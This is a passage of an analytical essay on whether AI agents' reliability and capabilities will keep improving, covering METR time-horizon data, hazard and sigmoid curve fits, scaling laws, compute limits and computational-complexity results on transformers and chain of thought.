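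### A half-life for AI agents

METR runs models on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the model completes a task of length *t* with probability 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would therefore have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

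To find the length at which a model succeeds with probability *q*, set 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup> equal to *q*, which gives *t* = *h* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*). The 80% horizon should then be 0.32*h*, and the 99% horizon 0.0145*h*. METR's figures allow a check of the first:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
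| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

METR's 80% horizons are all shorter than the constant-hazard formula implies. The same is true of the 80% horizons that a reader lists for twelve OpenAI models in the discussion of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. A constant hazard would make a model's 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but for these twelve models the ratio was between 3.5 and 6.8. Models are therefore less dependable on short tasks than their 50% horizons would suggest.

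It is hard to say how much less. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A METR researcher replied that METR's method already largely captures this, and gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer set of tasks, compared with about five minutes in Moss's analysis. A statistician who works with METR built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

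People become less reliable on longer tasks too. According to the same post on METR's horizons, the people METR hired had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks. METR thinks they had too little incentive to persist, so the figures probably understate what professionals can do. But a critic who says models will never be dependable on long tasks should compare them with how people actually perform.

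### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord later dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits METR's data with a Weibull curve, 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. If this is right, the longer a model has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment.

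But the same curve can appear when every task has a constant hazard, as Ord noted in his first paper. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The combined 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The 80% horizon is then 0.22 of the 50% horizon, instead of the 0.32 that a single constant hazard would give. As tasks get longer, the success rate on hard ones drops first, so the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones.

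Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed how to separate these explanations using repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task, because either way the model has to get through two hours. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for a mixture of them, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the hazard fell during a task, one success on the two-hour task would be more likely than two successes on the one-hour task.

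Zhao found no model for which METR's data showed this. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence suggested a rising hazard, while the newer results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These conclusions also assume that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model, the data would look the same as if the hazard were rising. Testing this assumption requires versions of the same task at several lengths.

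For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the differences between tasks matter at least as much. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was within that range, but its chance of success varied from task to task. It was already dependable on some tasks, and a user who could identify those in advance could rely on it for them.

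### From 14 minutes to 16 hours

Under a constant hazard, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours requires a 69-fold increase, or about six doublings. The model's 50% horizon would then be about 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

This assumes that the doublings continue, which is a separate question, and that the curve keeps its shape while it moves to longer tasks. It also depends heavily on what the shape is. If Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the possibilities include:

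| Shape of the curve | 99% horizon | Doublings needed to reach 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 min | 6.1 |
| METR's type of curve, matching its 80% horizon | 4 min | 7.8 |
| Weibull curve, matching its 80% horizon | 2 min | 8.8 |
| Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 | 50 sec | 10.2 |

Fits to all of METR's data can differ by more. Ord says the Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

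METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Being 95% confident that a model succeeds 99% of the time requires about 300 successes in a row. A few broken tasks could also ruin the measurement, since a model can't score 99% if 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. That is reasonable, but we can't rule out a small, permanent error rate from the two lower horizons.

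Even a gap of ten doublings does not rule out reliable success in principle, but it means a model can look impressive on day-long tasks several years before anyone should let it do them unsupervised.

### When occasional success is enough

A model doesn't have to be reliable on its own if a program can recognise a correct answer, as Lean can with a proof. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, at least one of *m* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>. At a success rate of 5%, 100 attempts include at least one success 99.4% of the time, so the model and the checker together are dependable.

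Repetition helps with tasks somewhat beyond a model's reach but becomes impractical for tasks well beyond it. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares its success rate, so 5% becomes 0.25%. A hundred attempts would then have only a 22% chance of producing at least one success. A model would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to succeed at a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, and about a million for a task twenty times as long.

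Without a checker, there is no way to tell the five right answers in the hundred attempts from the 95 wrong ones. Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. An imperfect checker may not be enough either. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, almost half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. When right answers are rarer, the checker has to reject a larger share of the wrong ones for its accepted answers to be equally reliable.

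The calculation also fails if the attempts aren't independent. As with GPT-4's 12% on planning problems, a 5% success rate could mean that a model always solves the same few tasks and never the rest, in which case 100 attempts are no better than one. This is partly true of METR's tasks. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, and retrying would help mainly with those. Even with a perfect checker, it would probably solve only about two-thirds of the tasks near that horizon.

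Retrying is also dangerous when an action can't be undone, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a file. A bad proof, by comparison, wastes only computing time. If 1% of attempts do serious harm, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of doing it at least once. LeCun's assumption that errors are unrecoverable is right for these actions. Developers can let a model practise on a copy of the system, which works only if the copy is realistic, or ask a person to approve the final step, which works only if the person notices the mistake.

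### What would make unreliability permanent

Anyone defending this claim would have to specify the level of reliability, the length of the task and the safeguards around the model. Models will probably never be perfect, but no person or company is perfect either. The claim that models will never be 99% reliable on a week's work, even with a checker and repeated attempts, would be worth arguing about.

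The critic then has to explain why better training can't push the rate of unrepaired errors below some level, and why the system can't catch the remaining errors by checking its work or voting. The argument would be strongest for errors that every copy of a model shares and that outsiders can't easily detect. Errors in research judgement may be an example, since it can take years to find out whether a project was worth doing. But people make shared errors too, so the critic would also have to explain how human institutions reach a reliability that models can't.

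Some evidence could support such a claim. If the hazard is constant, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails on about 1.1% of 15-minute tasks, and each doubling of the horizon halves that rate. Suppose instead that the failure rate on 15-minute tasks stayed near 1% while the horizon doubled four or five times, and that people who checked the failures found the tasks were sound. The failure rate would then appear to have a floor, which might not be permanent but would give the critic a specific limit to explain.

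## Arguments that progress will level off

Progress could stop because the error rate can't fall below some minimum. A critic can also argue more generally that each improvement is harder to get than the last, so models will approach some maximum performance and stay there. This is the simplest barrier that fits the record, because performance has to rise before it can level off. Models' partial success therefore doesn't refute the argument. But the argument would fit almost any record of success, so the record alone can't support it.

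### Why a levelling curve looks exponential at first

Forecasters usually draw such a curve as a logistic sigmoid. For METR's 50% time horizon *h*, the formula is

*h*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>),

where *C* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the inflection point, the date when the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. On that date *h* is exactly half of *C*. Long before it, the exponential in the denominator is so large that the 1 next to it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to *C*e<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>, an ordinary exponential.

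The growth rate at any moment is *k*(1 − *h*/*C*), so it falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that models have reached. Suppose horizons double every four months at first and the ceiling is 100 hours. When the horizon reaches one hour, growth is only 1% slower than at the start. At ten hours it is 10% slower, which lengthens the doubling time to about four and a half months. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so nobody could detect such a small change in its data.

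Steady exponential growth is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but almost no evidence about one fifty times higher.

### What the argument has to supply

To argue that progress will level off before models reach a capability, one needs a mechanism that slows progress, an estimate of the ceiling, and a reason to think the ceiling is below that capability. Epidemic forecasters have all three, because they know why infections will slow and can get the maximum from a census before that happens. On the first day of an outbreak in a town of 10,000 people, anyone can rule out 20,000 residents catching the disease.

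In AI, people often estimate the ceiling from the curve itself, which is much less reliable than deriving it from the mechanism that limits progress. Alexander's demand for a model of AI progress is mainly a demand for that mechanism. A critic could supply one and still not show that language models will never reach a given capability, because a ceiling of 100 hours doesn't rule out a capability that needs a ten-hour horizon.

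### The Wharton paper

The best-known attempt to show that progress will level off concerns METR's trend. On METR's original set of tasks, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster recently, with a doubling time on the newer set of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. METR had said in its original paper that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to newer data, covering the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

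The leading models just before and after the inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling must be low, at roughly 200 minutes.

They also propose a second model, which treats a language model's horizon as a product of two abilities:

*h* = γ<sub>1</sub> · *b* · (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> · *r*).

Here *b* is the base ability that comes from bigger models, better data and ordinary further training, and *r* is what training to reason adds, which is zero for a model without that training. The two constants set how much each ability contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the abilities because reasoning training is useless without a strong base model. Each ability follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account,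 base ability was levelling off because scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning training arrived in time to keep the overall trend going.

A theorem describes a simplified version of the model, in which *k* components have evenly spaced inflection points. At first their product grows like e<sup>*kx*</sup>, where *x* is time. Each component stops contributing once it flattens, so the growth rate falls from about *k* to *k* − 1, then *k* − 2, until the last component flattens and growth ends. A forecast from this model therefore depends on the total number of components, which can't be determined from past data.

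Their comparison of the fits includes two variants of the second model, which replace the sigmoids with other curves. The last column is the square root of the error they report:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 min |
| Two components, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 min |
| Two components, flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 min |
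| Two components, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 min |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this comparison. They scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them, some of their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison unfair because the fits had different goals. They haven't validated the assumption that the abilities multiply. They also accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make a rigorous one. The conference version, *Position* (2026), has the much firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract repeats that disclaimer.

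### What fitting in minutes does

The largest difference in fitting targets is that Ge and colleagues fitted the plain sigmoid to horizons in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. A curve that puts it at five minutes is wrong by a factor of 150, but this error adds only about 25 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by five minutes, or 3%, adds the same amount. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would be far larger. When the curve is fitted in minutes, its shape therefore depends mostly on the five models from 2025. A sigmoid has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit five points closely whether or not growth is slowing.

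The plain sigmoid also had an advantage in the comparison, because its fit minimised the same error that the table reports. The table therefore partly measures how each curve was fitted, as the last row shows. The model with two exponentials in that row becomes a single exponential like METR's if γ<sub>2</sub> is close to zero, so it couldn't do worse than the single exponential if both were fitted to minimise the same error, yet its error is more than eight times as large.

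METR's choice to fit logarithms can also be criticised, because it gives GPT-2 and GPT-3 a lot of influence over a forecast for 2027. But errors in measuring horizons tend to be proportional to the horizon, which favours logarithms. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a fit that misses by five minutes on average is far closer than the measurements justify. Models that attempt the same tasks share some of this uncertainty, and the shared part can shift the whole curve without changing its shape.

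However, the bend depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours. The last four leading models in the Wharton data all had horizons in that range, so a few unusually hard or easy tasks could have created or hidden the bend.

### How the two forecasts have done

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the Wharton data, and METR had published a horizon for it by December, seven weeks before the date on the Wharton preprint. That horizon was 289 minutes on the original tasks, well above the plain sigmoid's ceiling of about 200. But the confidence interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute the sigmoid.

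Later results are harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. METR gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR measured this on its newer tasks, where recent models tend to score higher. GPT-5's horizon rose the most on these tasks, by 55%, but a similar increase would raise the sigmoid's ceiling to only about five hours.

The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes a correction METR made in March 2026. A mistake in its statistical model had made the fitted curves too shallow, and fixing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other choices change the figure more. METR (2026) reports that leaving out the tasks whose descriptions are public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Adjusting for errors in the human times as well lowers it to between 5 and 6 hours, depending on the curve.

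A defender of the ceiling could combine the lowest of these estimates with the largest difference between the task sets to argue that Opus 4.6 is narrowly within it. That argument would fail for Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR puts at 16 hours or more.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander was right to list this curve among those that flattened too early, but he treated it as a forecast, when Ge and colleagues had offered it as an alternative worth considering.

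The two-component model must be judged separately, because it implied rapid growth until June 2026. METR's results agree with that, although horizons may have risen faster than the model predicted. Leading models' horizons grew about eightfold in the 14 months before the Wharton data end. At that pace they would have reached about four hours by February 2026, a third of METR's figure for Opus 4.6. Because the task sets differ and the margins of error are wide, this gap doesn't clearly show that the two-component model failed.

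The model's main prediction is limited growth in the horizon after June 2026. Reasoning reaches half of its final value at the inflection point, so it can add less than one further doubling after that date. Base ability should have little left to add by then. If leading models' horizons in mid-2027 are four times what they were in June 2026, the model is wrong.

METR's current tasks can't test whether progress is leveling off. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, none of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A separate evaluation in June put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours 18 minutes, less than Mythos Preview, but that result is too close to the limit of the task set to show whether a plateau has started. If horizons stop rising at around 20 hours, that could mean only that METR has run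 out of harder tasks.

### Four curves that agree about the past

METR rejects a logistic fit because it sees no sign of slowing. It adds that small changes in the data can enormously shift the ceiling of a logistic curve fitted only to its early part. This is a good reason to distrust the Wharton ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

Jonas Moss tested how much the data can settle in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. His Bayesian model estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each language model together, and then relates ability to release date. He tried four shapes for that relationship. They fitted METR's newer data about equally well, but their forecasts were very different:

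| Growth of the horizon | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law in ability | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating (quadratic in ability) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss found no sign in the data that growth had begun to slow, since the power law could have bent either way and it bent upwards. But a curve with a ceiling above all the measurements fitted just as well. A METR researcher suggested that data going back to 2019 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. Moss added those data, and the four curves still scored about the same. He concluded that the choice among the curves depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

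People who expect acceleration face the same ambiguity. Epoch AI tested whether progress has sped up by fitting a range of curves, including some that can only stay straight or bend upwards. Those restricted curves can help show whether growth accelerated, but they can't reveal an approaching plateau.

It is also unclear what a plateau in time horizons would mean. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder as they got longer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

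Some writers accept the exponential trend in horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, but note that we can't be sure how difficulty will rise beyond the current tasks. If week-long tasks are much harder than day-long ones, horizons could level off even while models improve as fast as ever. If they are hardly any harder, a small improvement in models could lengthen horizons sharply. A critic who predicts a plateau therefore has to specify whether horizons or ability will level off.

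### The floor in scaling laws

Scaling laws seem to offer the ceiling that curve fitting can't, because they contain an explicit limit. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that their loss followed

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>.

The loss *L*, which training minimises, is the average of −log *p*, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* does not change. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

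Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Even an infinitely large model with infinite data would improve on this by only 0.25. Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and the infinite model would give it about 18%.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original constants didn't fit them well. It estimates *E*, the floor, at 1.82. Its constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, almost the same as before, but only 0.16 of that is above the floor. Here too, the two curves give nearly the same loss for an existing model but different limits, and the second leaves about a third less room for improvement.

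Whatever its exact value, *E* is a limit on predicting text. Much of what people write is unpredictable. No amount of intelligence would reveal whether a stranger's shopping list continues with eggs or milk, so failing to guess it doesn't show a lack of ability. Other text is predictable, but only with great ability. If a document gives a very large number and then its prime factors, the number determines the factors, but a model would have to find them to predict them. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would have to do many things that no person can.

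Rare abilities also barely affect average loss. If one token in a million depends on a difficult derivation, a model that learns the derivation hardly reduces its loss. The loss curve could look flat whether or not such abilities were appearing. To infer a limit on capability from a floor on loss, a critic would need a law that connects them, and nobody has found one that holds across capabilities. Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further because it rewards correct answers rather than the prediction of human text.

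### Data, computing power and money

The terms that shrink are a better basis for a practical limit, because each further reduction takes much more computing power. With the original constants, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes 7.7 times as many parameters and 12 times as much text. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so it grows by a factor of about 90, or about 50 with the revised constants. The next halving would multiply it by the same factor again.

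Text may run out before that. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. But if the original formula still holds at that scale, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have a data term of only 0.036, so most of the gain from adding text would have come before the text ran out. Developers can also generate new data, though Alexander notes that forecasters don't know how long researchers can keep finding ways to do this.

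Reinforcement learning has a different limit. When a method uses 1% of the computing power for training, developers can increase its share a hundredfold without a bigger budget, but only once. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) estimated that reasoning training could catch up with the largest training budgets in about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then have to slow to that of those budgets, about fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and similarly forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

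If horizons tripled each year instead of growing tenfold, progress would slow but not level off. Starting from 16 hours, they would reach a working month of about 167 hours in a little over two years instead of about one.

Total spending on AI also has to slow, because if it tripled every year from $100 billion, it would exceed the annual output of the world economy within seven years. *What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025) projected that current trends would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, an enormous but possible amount. Alexander wrote in 2026 that forecasters who model these costs expect companies to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years.

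A slowdown in computing power would matter more the more other progress relies on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that finding better algorithms also takes experiments that need computing power, so horizons grow more slowly when computing power does. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than it would if the trend continued.

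This is the kind of argument Alexander asks for, with a mechanism and numbers that others can check. It is a strong reason to doubt the fastest forecasts. But a seven-year delay doesn't mean that language models will never reach a capability, and a budget limit rises when chips get cheaper or someone finds a more efficient method.

### How new methods have restarted growth

Progress has already appeared to stall once, and then resumed. On METR's newer tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, the November 2023 version has 3.6, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, has about six. METR hadn't yet made these measurements, but Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought at the time that capabilities were levelling off. Then o1-preview reached 19 minutes in September 2024, and o3 reached two hours in April 2025.

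The size of the stall is uncertain. On the original tasks, GPT-4's horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes over the same eight months. These models also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found horizons least informative. Still, a forecaster in early 2024 who fitted a sigmoid to the newer figures would have put the ceiling at a few minutes.

If the Wharton team's two-component model is right, a forecaster who predicted that progress would level off would have been partly correct, because base ability started to flatten in late 2024. The forecaster could have been right that scaling base models alone would bring smaller and smaller gains, but was wrong about language models in general.

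Another restart like this isn't guaranteed. Reasoning training is one example, and researchers worked on chain of thought and reinforcement learning for years before combining them successfully. Ge and colleagues say that anyone who extends METR's trend is in effect predicting further breakthroughs, and that exponential growth will end if they stop. That worry is reasonable, but a critic who concludes "never" has to explain why no later method could raise the ceiling again. A fitted curve can't show that, because methods not yet invented have had no effect on the data.

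## Mathematical limits and what they rule out

A theorem, unlike a fitted curve, can cover methods that nobody has invented yet. A proof that no efficient program can do a task applies to every program that anyone will ever write. Computer science has many results like this, and one of them is a good model for a prediction of "never" because it allows partial success but sets a fixed limit on it.

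### A ceiling at seven-eighths

The Max-E3SAT problem starts with a list of variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Every clause names three different variables and is satisfied if at least one of its three parts is true. The aim is to choose values for the variables that satisfy as many clauses as possible.

Tossing a coin to set each variable satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three parts are wrong, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A simple program can guarantee that share by setting the variables one at a time, always picking the value that leaves the higher expected number of satisfied clauses.

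In 1997, the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing to satisfy any fixed share of the clauses above 7/8 is NP-hard, even for lists where every clause can be satisfied at once. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fast program can guarantee to satisfy 88% of the clauses in every such list.

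This argument avoids the already-achieved problem. Simple arithmetic shows why 7/8 is easy to guarantee, and Håstad proved that guaranteeing more is hard. Neither result depends on how well programs have done so far. If guarantees had risen from 50% to 87.5% over the years, extending the trend to 95% would have been a mistake.

But Håstad's theorem limits only what a program can guarantee for every possible list, so a program could still do perfectly on every list anyone cares about. Many lists are easy. If every clause has a part like "A is true", a program can satisfy them all by making every variable true. If a list has only 20 variables, a program can try all of the roughly one million combinations. Engineers routinely use software that satisfies every clause in practical problems with millions of clauses.

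### Which kind of "can't"?

Few predictions about language models come with a proof, so it helps to ask what a proof would have to show. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they would need:

| Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|
| No program can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
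| A program could produce it, but only in an impractical amount of time | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
| A fast program could produce it, but a model can't learn to from a feasible amount of data | Noam Chomsky's contrast between language models and children, who learn from very little data |
| Language models can't represent it | The phrase "stochastic parrots", if it compares models to programs that count short word sequences |
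| Producing it isn't computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that training on text alone can't teach meaning |

These claims need different evidence. For example, a program that only counts sequences of a fixed length can't add arbitrarily large numbers, so the fourth claim is true of such programs. Whether it is true of language models depends on how similar they are to those programs.

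Guerzhoy finds that many arguments that sound stronger are about learnability. People who say that language models have no world models or can't reason about interventions rarely argue that no network could represent these things. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, so the remaining question is whether training would find the right network.

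In 2020, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and got incorrect completions. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", but GPT-3 could do such sums. If their argument was about learnability, as Guerzhoy thinks, they underestimated how much arithmetic a model can learn from text.

Guerzhoy's finding partly reflects his rule for unclear cases, which is to treat the claim that models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning. He also reads Ada Lovelace as saying that no program could originate anything, whereas Turing preferred Hartree's milder reading. Still, the classification is useful because people have to choose a category. Guerzhoy concludes that even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proof, usually because nobody can define the human ability well enough or because the known theorems are about worst cases.

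### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers have a proved limit on what they can represent. The universal approximation theorem does not contradict this limit, because it assumes inputs of a fixed size, and a transformer has to handle short and long texts with the same network.

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, it updates its information about every token using the tokens before it, all at the same time. A step that depends on the result of another step has to happen in a later layer. A model with 100 layers can therefore do only a limited number of such steps in a row before it answers, however long the text is.

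Suppose a prompt describes a shell game with five cups, lists a series of swaps and asks where the ball ends up. Following the swaps in order takes one step per swap. A network can use fewer steps by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, all at once, and then pairing the results until one is left. This takes ten rounds for about 1,000 swaps and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the network's number of layers is fixed.

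Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length. If TC<sup>0</sup> is as small as most experts believe, no such transformer can do any of the following for inputs of every length:

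- follow every process that has a fixed number of possible states, such as the shell game
- work out whether a network of one-way streets connects one place to another
- solve systems of linear equations

Better training can't overcome this limit, because it holds for every setting of the network's parameters. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model must fail. If each round of combining swaps took four layers, a 100-layer model could do 25 rounds, enough for about 33 million swaps. A real model that loses track after 50 swaps is failing for some other reason, probably because it never learned the method.

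### What chain of thought adds

The shell game becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, since it then needs only the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from such intermediate tokens, depending on how many it writes for an input of length *n*:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
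| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need very little memory (still not the one-way streets, on standard assumptions) |
| About *n* | Every process with a fixed number of states, and some harder problems |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last two rows, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what changed. When it needs to know what is in some cell of the tape, it looks back to the most recent token that recorded a change there. A machine that takes *t* steps therefore needs only about *t* tokens. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate the transformer in about *n*² + *t*² steps, because each new token involves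 looking back at all the earlier ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*n*² + *t*²),

where TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) is the set that some transformer can solve with *t* intermediate tokens.

A long enough chain of thought therefore removes the limit on one pass, which Kambhampati and colleagues cited to argue that language models can't plan. The limit of P remains, but it applies to every fast program on an ordinary computer.

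Solving the street problem this way takes about *n*² tokens for a prompt of *n* tokens, so a 10,000-token prompt would require about 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer that many times is probably impractical. A model with a harness could instead write a short conventional program that solves the problem almost instantly.

The proofs also idealise the model. Its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, the text can be arbitrarily long, and the proof that transformers can imitate Turing machines uses a slightly modified design. Most importantly, that proof shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Later work such as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) examines learning.

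### A proof about learning

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious mathematical argument for "never". It claims to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by machine learning.

They give their opponents every advantage. An imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Dr. Ingenia has to find one of limited length, and it doesn't have to be very good. If *B* is the set of all behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* the set that people might show in situation *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

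P(*A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>*) ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε.

The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour would be acceptable. The margin ε can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. The learning method can even fail most of the time.

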